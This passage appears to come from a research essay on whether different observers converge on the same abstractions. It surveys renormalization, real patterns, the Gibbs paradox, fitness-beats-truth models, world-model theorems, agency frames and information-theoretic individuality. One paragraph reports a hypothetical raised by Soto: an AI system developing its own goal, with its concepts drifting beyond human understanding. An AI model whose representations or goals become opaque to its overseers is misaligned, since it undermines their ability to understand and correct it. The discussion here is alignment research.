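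Other physicists have since used mutual information in different ways. *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (2026) requires each coarse-graining step to preserve the mutual information between a region and everything outside it, near or far, so a step can discard only information internal to the region. *Mutual information as a measure of renormalizability* (2025) considers mutual information between scales instead of between regions of space. It tests whether a quantum field theory can be renormalized by measuring how much information the field's long and short waves share, and how quickly that amount falls as their scales move apart.

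There is also some evidence that networks rely on relevant variables when a task calls for them. *Neural Renormalization Group Flow for Percolation* (2026) studies a network that has to pick out a connected cluster stretching across a grid whose sites are filled at random. The network applies one learned coarse-graining map at every scale, and its good performance depended on its internal variables changing with scale as the renormalization group predicts. However, the repeated map was part of the network's design, and a network without one might solve the task differently.

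### Parameters that stop mattering

Machta and colleagues asked how well an observer could infer the parameters of a microscopic model from coarse observations. They used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the probabilities of the observations change when the parameters change slightly. An observer needs only a little data to estimate a combination of parameters that has a large eigenvalue in this matrix.

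The first example is a set of particles that hop along a line. Seven parameters set the probabilities that a particle stays put or moves up to three sites either way. After one step, an observer can measure all seven equally well. After many steps, the observer can still easily measure how fast particles appear or vanish and how fast the cloud of particles drifts. The rate at which the cloud spreads is the next easiest to measure, and the finer features of the hopping rule become harder and harder to infer.

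Two rules show how this happens. Under the first, a particle hops one site left or right with equal probability at each step. Under the second, it stays where it is three times in four and otherwise hops two sites left or right. The rules are easy to tell apart after one step, when the share of particles at the starting point is zero under the first and 75% under the second. After 100 steps, about 8% are at the starting point under either rule, and the particles' positions have a standard deviation of ten sites. An observer who sees only this later distribution can't easily tell which rule produced it, and doesn't need to know to predict how it will spread.

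Machta and colleagues described the two-dimensional Ising model with 13 parameters, for an external field and the couplings between each spin and several nearby spins. At each step, they hid more sites of a 64 × 64 magnet at its critical point. The two combinations of parameters that correspond to temperature and field stayed almost as easy to measure, while the others became steadily harder to measure.

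Machta and colleagues found a similar ranking in models from other fields, including one of signalling inside cells, although nobody has a systematic way to coarse-grain most of these models. In some of them, estimating the least important parameter combination shown would take about ten billion times as much data as estimating the most important. But the ranking depends on how the observer measures the system. Machta and colleagues found no such steep ranking when they observed the hopping particles and the magnet at the microscopic scale, and they expected none in experiments that measure parameters one at a time. So an observer whose instruments are good enough to observe molecules may have no reason to prefer the coarse variables.

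*Invariance before structure* (2026) calls this parameter-space compression and distinguishes it from state-space compression, which summarises what a system is doing at one moment. According to the paper, parameter-space compression is why neural networks tend to learn similar representations from different starting points and with different architectures. The distinction matters for boundaries because two observers of ink in water may agree on how fast ink spreads without agreeing on where one drop ends and the next begins.

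### How much the observer chooses

These results support the natural abstraction hypothesis only if the relevant variables come from the system and not from the physicist's choices. The physicist chooses how to group the spins, where to set the cutoff (the finest detail the model includes) and which of the new interactions to ignore. Different groupings can give different flows. Whether a variable is relevant also depends on the fixed point. In the chain, heat is relevant near absolute zero, where a small gap between tanh K and 1 doubles at each step, but near K = 0 the coupling is irrelevant and fades. Similarly, the value of entropy depends on which variables an observer tracks.

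The critical exponents, however, don't depend on these choices within a wide class of schemes. Suppose one physicist groups the two-dimensional magnet into 2 × 2 blocks and another into 3 × 3 blocks. A small difference from the critical temperature grows about twofold per step for the first and threefold for the second. The factor is the block's width raised to the power 1/ν, so both physicists find ν = 1. Koch-Janusz and Ringel point out that an exact calculation preserves critical behaviour whatever rule one uses. In practice nobody can keep every interaction, so the rule has to produce short-range interactions that can safely be cut off. Removing spins from the two-dimensional grid doesn't produce such interactions and, as Lenggenhager and colleagues note, gives no critical fixed point. A physicist also can't choose the fixed point freely, because the magnet's temperature determines whether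 it heads for order or disorder.

The two physicists converge on temperature and field even though they divide the magnet into different blocks. Two neighbouring spins may be in the same block for one physicist and in different blocks for the other, but this doesn't matter because the edges of the blocks have no physical significance.

They also start from a shared notion of distance, which other subjects may lack. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) notes that machine learning has no precise definition of scale in data or models, let alone a canonical one. Greenspan and colleagues similarly point out that "nearby" inside a network could mean neighbouring words, similar inputs or similar internal activity. They expect different choices to give different flows, some of which may lead to similar descriptions. They say that in physics, many notions of scale lead to the same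 theory. Distance can also be defined in several ways in a ledger of payments, where two accounts can be close in address, in spending habits or in how often they pay each other.

Another objection is that theories at different scales may not connect smoothly. In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), the philosopher Robert Batterman argued that the limits connecting physical theories are often singular, meaning that the behaviour near the limit differs in kind from the behaviour at it. For example, the wave theory of light does not turn smoothly into ray theory as the wavelength shrinks. Where rays bunch together, as in the bright curve on the surface of a cup of coffee, ray theory predicts infinite brightness, while wave theory predicts finite brightness with fringes that become finer at shorter wavelengths. Explaining the pattern requires both rays, which locate the curve, and waves, which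 account for the fringes. The transition from quantum to classical mechanics has similar features. On this view, physics consists of theories that each work at their own scale, and a learner at one scale may not be able to reach another scale's concepts by small steps.

Singular limits don't always prevent observers from agreeing. A perfectly sharp phase transition exists only in an infinite magnet, yet Koch-Janusz and Ringel estimated its exponent from magnets 128 spins wide. The patchwork is mostly a problem for agreement between observers at different scales. Two observers who study light at everyday scales may both come to describe it as rays, even if an observer at the scale of a single wavelength never does.

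Translation between scales tends to go from fine to coarse. An observer of molecules could in principle calculate the position of an arm, just as Bob could work out Alice's latent from a raw recording. The renormalization group explains why an observer of limbs can ignore the molecules, but it gives the observer of molecules no reason to calculate the arm's position.

### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett took a middle position in *Real Patterns* (1991). He held that a pattern in data is real if it allows a more efficient description than listing the data item by item, whether or not anyone has found that description. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A *glider* is a small pattern of switched-on cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. No cell moves, but someone who tracks gliders can predict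 much of what happens with far less calculation than updating every cell, as long as the gliders don't run into anything.

Dennett accepted that two people might see different patterns in the same data. One may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few, and both could make money by betting on what comes next. He considered both patterns real.

James Ladyman and Don Ross developed this into a theory of what exists in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They add that some physically possible observer must be able to use the pattern for prediction, and that the pattern must track something about the world that nobody can track without it. They conclude that what exists is relative to scale. A table is real at the scale of rooms, but a description at the scale of electrons contains no tables. Whether a pattern helps with prediction at a given scale is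 a fact about the world, so the table's existence isn't a matter of opinion.

On this view, the person may be real for the observer of limbs and absent from the best description at the scale of molecules, without either observer being mistaken. In payment data, the person is a real pattern in the ledger if two cards fall out of use together when their owner dies and no description in terms of separate accounts captures this as efficiently. But a household may pass the same test, just as it could be a natural latent over card histories. The view allows both patterns and doesn't settle which one an observer with room for only one should use, so it is more useful for identifying which boundaries exist than which are privileged.

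### Blocks and enclosures

The magnets in these examples are homogeneous, meaning that every part of the grid obeys the same rules, so a physicist can use the same kind of block everywhere and treat its edges as arbitrary. Organisms and firms are not homogeneous. In *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems*, Gökmen, Biswas and colleagues (2023) describe inhomogeneity as a fundamental challenge for the renormalization group, and mention biological tissue among the systems they would like to understand.

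The mutual-information method can be extended to irregular networks by letting the coarse variable differ from region to region. The main example is a dimer model on a quasicrystal, a tiling of squares and rhombuses that never repeats exactly. The algorithm found how many binary digits were needed to describe each type of region. Regions with eight links to their surroundings needed four, while those with three links needed two. In the eight-link regions, it used eight of the sixteen possible codes, equally often, and these corresponded to the eight directions in which a link could point. The coarse variables then behaved like dimers on a larger copy of the tiling.

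Even here, Gökmen and colleagues had to specify the regions before the algorithm could summarise them, though the tiling's structure suggested natural ones and the results didn't depend on their exact shape. They also tested the algorithm on random networks where linked sites tend to take opposite values, and it found the best division of the sites into two groups. Linked sites mostly belong to opposite groups in such a division, so most of the influence runs between the groups, whereas a boundary around a body or a firm needs most of the influence to run inside it.

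Suppose someone divides a crowded room into cubes a metre wide and applies the method to each. One cube might contain half of a person and the corner of a table. The method would give the best short summary of that cube for predicting distant parts of the room, and the summary might include how the arm inside the cube is moving. It wouldn't show that a cube half a metre to the left would contain more of the person and none of the table. To find that out, the observer would have to compare many possible enclosures and measure how much influence crosses the edge of each. No single block of space would isolate a firm with offices in several cities, so the observer would first need to define which of its parts are close together by something other than physical distance.

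## Arguments and theorems on sensors and goals

In the physics examples, every observer wanted to predict the same thing, the state of the distant environment. An observer with other aims or instruments might have no use for the variables that survive coarse-graining. In February 2024, Martín Soto, an AI alignment researcher, raised this objection with Wentworth, using a gas as an example.

### One particle in a gas

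Soto suggested that people find pressure useful because they are large and care about large-scale patterns. An observer that cared only about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it.

Wentworth answered that pressure, volume and temperature would still be the right summary, because they contain almost all the information that current observations of the gas can give about its later state, including the particle's position. He allowed one exception, for an observer who cares only about, for example, the tenth binary digit of the particle's position. No observation improves on guessing that digit, so the best summary is empty.

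Soto didn't accept this. Each value of the pressure groups a huge number of detailed states of the gas, and the particle's position groups the same states differently. Learning the pressure tells you essentially nothing about which part of the box the particle is in, so an observer that cares about the particle's position gains nothing by tracking the pressure.

Wentworth replied that observers can't track just any grouping they like. Their instruments determine which states they can tell apart, and they can choose only to ignore some of what the instruments register. The particle's motion is chaotic, so an observer would need extremely precise measurements to predict where it will be much later. A molecule in ordinary air collides about seven billion times a second, and each collision multiplies any error in its predicted path by a hundred or more. An initial error of a billionth of a molecule's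 width therefore grows to the full width within five collisions, in less than a nanosecond.

Wentworth is right that the three variables are sufficient for this prediction, but only volume is needed. The particle will be somewhere in the box, and pressure and temperature don't narrow that down. Soto's observer can find pressure but has no reason to use it. With a better instrument, the observer could tag the particle and see which end of the box it was in. This would improve the prediction for a while, but in a box of still air ten centimetres wide, diffusion erases most of this information in a minute or two.

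Soto concluded that an observer's sensors determine which groupings it can track, and that a natural abstraction is a good summary of those groupings. Observers with different sensors may therefore have different natural abstractions. If an abstraction is instead a summary for predicting one chosen quantity, it also depends on the observer's goal. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

Soto then asked Wentworth why goals didn't worry him. An AI system might develop a goal about some arrangement of molecules, and its concepts might change to suit that goal until people no longer understood them. Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. In a board game whose winning condition stays secret until late in the game, players do better if they gather resources and information early and build tools that will help whatever the condition turns out to be. An agent in this position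 learns many abstractions and can learn others when it needs them. He thinks people are like this, because they don't track every object but could learn almost any natural abstraction if they had to. He expects the same of powerful AI systems.

Soto added that people can't see infrared light but have built thermal cameras. Two observers that keep extending their senses in this way may become able to track much the same things, though their starting points could still have some effect. One could define natural abstractions as summaries that serve most observers well on average, but this definition won't help much if observers differ widely. The important question is how far capable observers converge in practice, which neither Soto nor Wentworth could quantify.

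### Two kinds of argon

A new instrument can also lead observers to distinguish two substances they had treated as one, as Jaynes argued in *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992). Suppose a partition divides a box in half, with the same amount of gas on each side at the same temperature and pressure. If the gases are different, removing the partition lets them mix and raises the entropy by nR log 2, where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant. The increase is the same however similar the two gases are, but it is zero if they are the same gas.

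Jaynes, following the nineteenth-century physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, saw no paradox in this, because entropy depends on what the experimenter has chosen to observe and control. Entropy is k log W, where k is Boltzmann's constant and W measures how many detailed states are compatible with the chosen quantities. Two experimenters who choose different quantities can both be right when they assign different entropies to the same gas with its atoms in the same positions.

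He imagines two kinds of argon, identical except that one dissolves in Whifnium, an element nobody has discovered yet. For now, nobody can separate the two kinds or notice them mixing, and physicists who assign argon no entropy of mixing predict every measurement correctly. Once someone discovers Whifnium, an experimenter can make a piston from it. The soluble argon passes through the piston while the other kind pushes against it and does work. With half a mole of each kind at 300 kelvin, this yields about 860 joules. A second piston, which lets only the insoluble kind through, brings the total to about 1,730 joules. This equals the temperature multiplied by the entropy of mixing that the experimenter now assigns.

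An onlooker who doesn't know about the two kinds of argon sees heat turn entirely into work with no other change, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. But the experimenter with the pistons could be misled in the same way if the soluble argon were itself a mixture of two kinds. Jaynes concluded that any physical system has more large-scale variables than anyone observes or controls. McGlynn (2025), writing about the difficulties students and teachers have with Gibbs's approach, considers Jaynes's treatment logically consistent.

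The experimenter's choice has limits. Jaynes's account requires variables with reproducible relations, such as the relation between a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Although the number of kinds of argon depends on the equipment, the work that a Whifnium piston can extract does not. Someone who owns such a piston can still treat argon as one gas without making false predictions about experiments that don't use the piston.

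The two holders of a joint bank account are like the two kinds of argon. If the records show only the account number, the payments observer sees the same data whichever holder buys the groceries. If each holder has a card with its own number, the observer can notice that one of them has stopped commuting, but whether it has reason to distinguish them depends on what it is trying to forecast.

### Seeing what pays

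Evolution shapes animals' sensors to suit their goals. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman's *interface theory of perception* compares what an animal perceives to the icons on a computer screen. Two files in the same folder may be stored in unrelated parts of the disk, and the folder is useful because it hides this. Hoffman argues that evolution has given each species such an interface, and that even the objects people see may have no counterpart in the world. If so, there would be little reason to expect another kind of mind to perceive the same objects.

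The theory's main mathematical support comes from *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues. In their model, each state of the world has a prior probability and a fitness value, and produces one of a limited number of sensory states, possibly with noise. Two kinds of organism compete for territories they know only through their senses. A Truth organism works out the most probable world state behind each sensation, then picks the sensation whose estimated state has the highest fitness. A Fitness-only organism averages the fitness of all the world states that could have produced the sensation, weighted by their probabilities.

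Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two signals, here called A and B.

| Food | How common | Chance of signal A | Chance of signal B | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Signal A most probably comes from food 2 and signal B from food 3, so the Truth organism chooses A. But the average fitness is 5 for signal A and 6.6 for signal B, because food 1 usually produces B. The Fitness-only organism therefore chooses B and gains more fitness on average.

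According to the theorem, over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with probability at least (|X| − 3)/(|X| − 1), where |X| is the number of sensory states. This bound is a third for four sensory states and 98% for a hundred. Most of the proof follows from the definition of Fitness-only, which maximizes expected fitness, so Truth can at best equal it. The bound comes from counting how often the two would choose the same territory, but the count treats their choices as unrelated even though both organisms use the same fitness values. If each sensation could come from only one world state, for example, they would always agree and the bound would fail.

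The theorem also supports the interface theory less than its name suggests. The Fitness-only organism needs the probability of every world state given what it senses, whereas the Truth organism acts on only the most likely one. In the example, the Fitness-only organism does better because it allows for a one-in-five chance that signal B comes from the richest food. Prakash and colleagues argue that the theorem still holds when fitness functions change over time, because both organisms face the same function at any given moment. But an organism that recalculates expected payoffs for each new function has to keep track of the probabilities of world states, which amount to a good deal of knowledge about the world.

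Both organisms also have the same senses, so the theorem can't show which distinctions senses would evolve to make. Hoffman and his collaborators addressed this by simulating the evolution of senses. Under a single payoff, senses that grouped quantities by their payoff drove out senses that preserved the order of the quantities.

### Many tasks and one set of senses

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) objected in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that animals have more than one goal. They imagined a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog only had to lay eggs, it could perceive very fresh and very salty pools as the same, since both are bad for the eggs. But if it also eats fly larvae that live in fresh water, it has to tell the fresh pools from the salty ones.

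An animal could manage with distorted perception if fresh and salty pools looked alike when it was laying eggs and different when it was hungry. Berke and colleagues doubt that perception changes with goals in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them. They accept that psychologists dispute how far goals can alter perception, so their argument is conditional on perception staying fixed.

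Berke and colleagues simulated perceivers that saw eleven quantities of a resource in only two colours. They counted a perceiver as accurate if its colours divided the scale at a single point, such as red for one to five and green for six to eleven. Each generation had 1,000 perceivers, and those that collected higher payoffs tended to have more offspring. The perceivers knew the current payoff function but couldn't change their colours to suit it. After 1,500 generations with one payoff function, the most common perceiver was inaccurate in 92% of simulations. With 200 payoff functions, it was accurate in most simulations, and with 2,000 it was accurate in 97%.

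This is good evidence that varied goals favour keeping the order of the quantities, but it is weaker evidence about boundaries. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of perceivers split the scale into a group of five quantities and a group of six, although nothing about the resource changes at that point. They agreed on a boundary near the middle because they all had only two colours and the same tasks, which were spread over the whole scale. The payoff functions were also smooth, so neighbouring quantities tended to have similar payoffs, which made it useful to group them together.

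Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proved a more general result. Suppose an observer has one fixed way of encoding the world and uses it for many tasks, each of which requires it to estimate some quantity f(w) that depends on the world's state w. Dalla Riva defines the distance between two states as

σ²(w₁,w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²],

where the average is over tasks, weighted by how common and how important they are. If the distance is zero, the observer can merge the two states at no cost. If it is positive, merging them causes errors. So an encoding supports the best possible performance on every task exactly when it merges only states at zero distance.

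Take a couple who earn the same salary. There are four states, since both may have jobs, or only the first person, or only the second, or neither. A lender that wants to forecast the household's income needs to know only how many of them are working, so it can merge the two middle states. If the lender also wants to know whether the first person can repay a loan in her own name, those states come apart:

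| Who has a job | Household income, in salaries | Can the first person repay? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | Yes |
| Only the first | 1 | Yes |
| Only the second | 1 | No |
| Neither | 0 | No |

The first task requires three internal states, and the two tasks together require four. New tasks can add distinctions but never remove any, because the existing tasks still depend on them. The fitness-beats-truth result corresponds to the case of a single task. If the observer has too few internal states for all the distinctions, the best encoding merges the states whose confusion harms performance least. Two observers that perform the same tasks in different proportions may then merge different states.

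Dalla Riva also recounts an objection Anderson made in 2015. An animal that perceives only how well its needs are met can tell that its water level is wrong, but not whether to drink more or less. Even a single need may therefore require perception that preserves the order of quantities, from less to more.

The pressure towards shared distinctions depends on using one encoding for every task. A bank can avoid this pressure by training separate models to detect fraud and forecast income, each directly from the raw records.

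### What a competent agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must know to achieve many different goals, whatever its internal design. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another is fixed. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. They call an agent competent if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

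They proved that the choices of such an agent reveal the probabilities that govern its environment. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door, and the agent must pull it 100 times and aim for the door to open either at most k times or more than k times. Its first action shows which result it is aiming for. A competent agent usually aims for the likelier one. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is about 30, the lever must work about 30% of the time.

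The table gives the bound for an agent with a failure rate δ of 10%.

| Sub-goals | Largest error for a 50% event | Largest error for a 1% event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 percentage points | 4.9 percentage points |
| 100 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

With 100 sub-goals, the possible error for a 1% event is larger than the event's probability, so the agent might not know that the event can happen. This matters for persons, because some of the best evidence that two cards have one owner comes from rare events, such as the owner's death. An agent could do well at moderately complex goals without modelling such events.

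Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at goals it must achieve with its next action and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. Only goals that take several steps require a model. They then trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities was low and shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as the bound does.

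*World Models in Pieces* (2026) relaxes the requirement of competence at every goal. It proves that an agent can be general and still fall short on some goals, and that competence at the goals bearing on one transition is enough to guarantee an accurate model of that transition. For agents that rarely fail, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so cutting it to a tenth takes goals about ten times as long, compared with about a hundred times under the earlier bound. An agent may have an accurate model of some parts of its environment and no useful model of others, so two specialists in the same environment need not share any knowledge.

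The theorem's main limitation for boundaries is that it starts from a given set of states. If the states are bank balances, a competent agent must have a good model of how balances change, but it isn't clear what it must learn about anything the balances don't show directly. Richens and colleagues also say it is unclear what an agent must learn about latent variables when it sees only part of its environment, and a person is a latent variable to an observer of payments. They also point out that the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

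The recovered probabilities may also not be enough to determine which variables influence which. If two variables change together, an agent can achieve its goals without knowing which one affects the other, but an observer looking for the variables that carry influence across a boundary might need to know.

### Where an agent ends

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether something is an agent, and where the agent stops, depends on the observer's choices. The paper starts from a definition in which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt its behaviour to achieve them.

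The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, where you can draw the person's boundary at the hand or at the tip of the stick. Someone studying a learning program can likewise count its whole neural network as the agent, or only the last few layers, and this choice can change which behaviour is optimal for the agent. Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Goals are hard to attribute because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could be said to want 20 degrees, and a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

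Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their argument is philosophical and has no formal proof. Their examples show that observers have more than one choice, which is a weaker claim. The choice is still limited to a few boundaries. When someone grips a stick firmly, six numbers describe its position and orientation, so few variables pass between the hand and the stick, or between the tip and the ground, and a boundary at either place is good. A boundary around the person's left lung and the far half of the stick is much worse, because blood, air and nerve signals cross it in many places.

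Where to draw the boundary also depends on how long it needs to last. If the person leaves the stick by the door and goes to work, the two no longer move together. An observer who needs a boundary that will last the week therefore has reason to exclude the stick, unless it is a cane that the person takes everywhere.

Experiments can also narrow down the goals. If you open a window in winter, a working thermostat runs the heating for longer, but a stuck one doesn't. A wall stops a rolling rock, while a hiker walks round it. Crediting the rock with a goal adds nothing to a prediction based on its speed and the slope. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, as in Dennett's account of when to treat something as having beliefs and desires. An observer with particular data and a particular task would then have a reason to prefer one frame, although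 another observer might prefer a different one.

The comparison with frames of reference in physics is also incomplete. A passenger on a train and someone on the platform assign different speeds to the same suitcase, but each can calculate the speed the other would measure. Abel and colleagues leave the mathematics of agent frames to future work, so observers have no comparable rule for calculating what another observer would count as an agent.

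### From distinctions to persons

Observers with narrow goals can divide the world in odd ways. A frog whose only goal is to lay eggs can treat fresh and very salty water as the same thing, and an agent that looks only one step ahead may need no model at all. Broader goals remove much of this freedom, because an observer that has to succeed at many tasks must keep the distinctions those tasks depend on, and so must any other observer with the same tasks and data.

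But an observer can keep distinctions without dividing the world into units. For example, it could hold one enormous table listing every complete state of a room and the chance of each state following each other one. The table would satisfy Richens and colleagues' theorem and distinguish all the states that matter for any task, yet no part of it would correspond to a person.

An observer with limited memory has a reason to look for parts that change almost independently. Suppose ten people in a room each stand in one of ten places, and each moves without regard to the others. A table for predicting the whole room needs 10²⁰ entries, one for each pair of complete states. Ten separate tables, one for each person, need only 1,000 entries in total, so people are good candidates for the parts. If they move in couples, though, each couple needs its own table, and the couple becomes the better unit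 for predicting the room.

None of the theorems includes this argument from memory, and none shows that an observer will have a task that requires telling the members of a household apart, as the personal loan did. Wentworth told Soto that a capable AI system would probably track the general properties of humans, but he counted the properties of particular humans as more local matters. An observer of economies could know a lot about how people respond to rising prices without treating any one person as a unit.

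## Algorithms that search data for units

The argument from memory started with a list of people and showed when it is useful to model them singly or in couples. An algorithm that receives only raw variables has no such list, so it must search for candidate units. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023) counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and its environment, because each variable can go on either side and neither side can be empty. Ten variables allow 1,022 divisions, and fifty allow about a quadrillion.

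### Units that predict their own future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, proposed choosing among these divisions by how well a system's past predicts its future. They defined an individual as a group of variables that carries information from its past into its future. They wanted a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to identify its organisms with very few assumptions about life there.

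Let S be the system's present state, E the state of its environment, and S′ the system's next state. The information that S and E together give about S′ splits in two ways:

I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S)

I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E)

The first line credits the system with everything its own state predicts and leaves the environment only what it adds. The second credits the environment first. A revised version, *The information theory of individuality* (2020), takes three kinds of individuality from these terms:

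- *Organismal*, I(S′;S): what the system's state predicts by itself. An organism scores highly if it carries what it needs, including information about its surroundings.
- *Colonial*, I(S′;S|E): what the system's state adds once the environment is known. Microbes that regulate themselves through constant exchange with their surroundings are the intended case.
- *Environmentally determined*, I(S′;E|S): what the environment adds once the system's state is known. A vortex that depends on temperature differences in a fluid is an example.

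The three differ in the example of a lamp that is on half the time. In the last two rows of the table, someone moves or presses the button at random, half the time.

| Lamp | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes, whatever happens nearby | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Never changes, and a second lamp nearby always matches it | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Lights up only if someone has just moved | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
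| Switches over whenever someone presses a button | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the last row, neither the lamp nor the button predicts the lamp's next state alone, but the two together predict it perfectly.

All three quantities come in degrees. Individuals can also nest, since a body is the environment of its cells and a population is the environment of its bodies. *Community First Theory* (2026) applied related measures to small groups of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled freshwater organism. Soon after the cells divided, 97% of them were strongly coupled to their siblings. Later, when each group had eight cells, the futures of 27% of the cells depended almost entirely on their own states. The coupling partly returned before the next division, so a cell's individuality can rise and fall within hours.

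Finding an individual's boundary is harder than scoring one already chosen. Krakauer and colleagues suggested starting with a few variables and adding more for as long as the score improves. Adding an animal's metabolism to its muscles improves predictions of its behaviour, but they expected no improvement from adding a second animal's limbs. However, the enlarged system's score also includes predictions about those limbs, and their current position helps predict their next one, so adding them raises the total. Similarly, two unconnected lamps that never change have one bit each and two bits together.

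The 2020 version acknowledges that the organismal and colonial scores never fall as a system grows, and suggests a penalty for size. A fixed penalty per variable still wouldn't separate the lamps. If the penalty is less than one bit, the pair scores better than either lamp alone, and if it is more, including either lamp lowers the score. An algorithm can find two lamps only by comparing joint predictions with separate ones. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025), which looks for individuals among groups of species in a simulated ecosystem, uses a stricter condition: a group must predict its own future better than any of its parts does, and any addition must make the prediction worse.

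Exact copies raise another problem, because no measure of their content can tell them apart. Two identical gliders in the Game of Life, for example, have the same content, so each can be worked out from the other. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) therefore adds interventions to the definition. Someone who disturbs one glider can check whether the other changes too, which an observer who can only watch can't do.

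The 2020 version also compares its approach with neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which separates an organism from its surroundings by a Markov blanket. An algorithm could compute blankets at several scales by finding the variables that screen off each group, treating each group as one variable, and repeating. But blankets are easy to find. In the chain of spins, the two spins bordering a stretch screen it off from the rest, whether the stretch has ten spins or a thousand. On a square grid, a block of 100 spins has a blanket of 40 and a block of 10,000 has a blanket of 400, wherever you place the block. Larger blocks therefore have smaller blankets relative to their size, even when nothing distinguishes them. A blanket picks out a person only if it is much smaller than the blankets of other regions of the same size.

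### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel groups a system's states instead of its parts, so his theory helps more with choosing the level of detail at which to describe a system than with choosing its boundary. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), he scores each description by its *effective information*. To calculate this, you set the system to each of its states equally often and measure the mutual information between the state you set and the state that follows.

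Suppose a system has four states. Three of them shuffle at random among themselves, so each leads to any of the three with equal probability, and the fourth always leads to itself. If you set all four equally often, the four possible next states are also equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that you chose one of the shuffling states leaves log₂3 ≈ 1.585 bits, and knowing that you chose the fourth leaves none. The effective information is

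2 − ¾ × 1.585 ≈ 0.81 bits.

Merging the three shuffling states into one leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls such a gain over the detailed description *causal emergence*. The gain grows with the number of shuffling states, because the detailed description's effective information falls towards zero while the merged description's stays at 1 bit.

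Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, objected to the interventions that the theory assumes. In this example, the whole gain comes from changing how often each state is chosen. Choosing the four states equally often puts the system in one of the three shuffling states three times in four, but after merging them, Hoel chooses the merged state only half the time. If you keep the original odds of three to one, the merged description has 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed one. You can also get 1 bit without merging anything, by choosing the fourth state half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time.

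Eberhardt and Lee's other main objection is that Hoel's theory can merge states with quite different effects. Total cholesterol, for example, includes two kinds of lipid that affect heart disease differently, so the effect of raising it depends on which kind you raise. Hoel's theory would avoid this ambiguity by assuming an equal mixture, which Eberhardt and Lee consider arbitrary. They constructed a three-state system in which the theory merges two states whose transition probabilities differ by a total of 0.8, out of a possible 2.

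*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) defended the idea by testing more than a dozen measures of causal strength on a model system. All the measures showed emergence when transitions between states were very uncertain, and the choice of interventions made relatively little difference.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, then replaced effective information with a score equal to two fractions, *determinism* and *specificity*, added together, minus 1. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and specificity is high when different states have different successors. The four-state system scores 0.41. Merging two of the shuffling states raises this to 0.58, and merging all three raises it to 1. Hoel credits each scale with what it adds, here 0.17 and 0.42, whereas his earlier theory picked a single best scale. He also measures how evenly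 the gains are spread. Of the two eight-state systems he compared, the one with intermediate groups had a spread of 2.07 bits and the other 1.67.

Even with odds of three to one at both scales, the new score rises from 0.41 to 0.81 when the four states are merged into two. Both descriptions contain 0.81 bits of information about what happens next, but the score divides this by the most each could contain, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. An observer with limited memory has good reason to prefer the two-state description because it wastes less detail, but the merged states have no extra influence over the future.

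Searching for the best description also takes a lot of computation. There are 4,140 ways to group eight states and about 52 trillion ways to group twenty, so Hoel proposes shortcuts for larger systems. His revised method follows a single sequence of mergers from fine to coarse, and he has not yet combined sequences that divide the system in incompatible ways.

### Communities in networks

*Community detection* can search networks with millions of nodes for groups whose members have many links to one another and few to outsiders. If influence runs along the links, such a group has something close to a boundary.

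Many of these algorithms maximise *modularity*, which compares the share of links inside each group with the share expected by chance:

Q = Σ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²]

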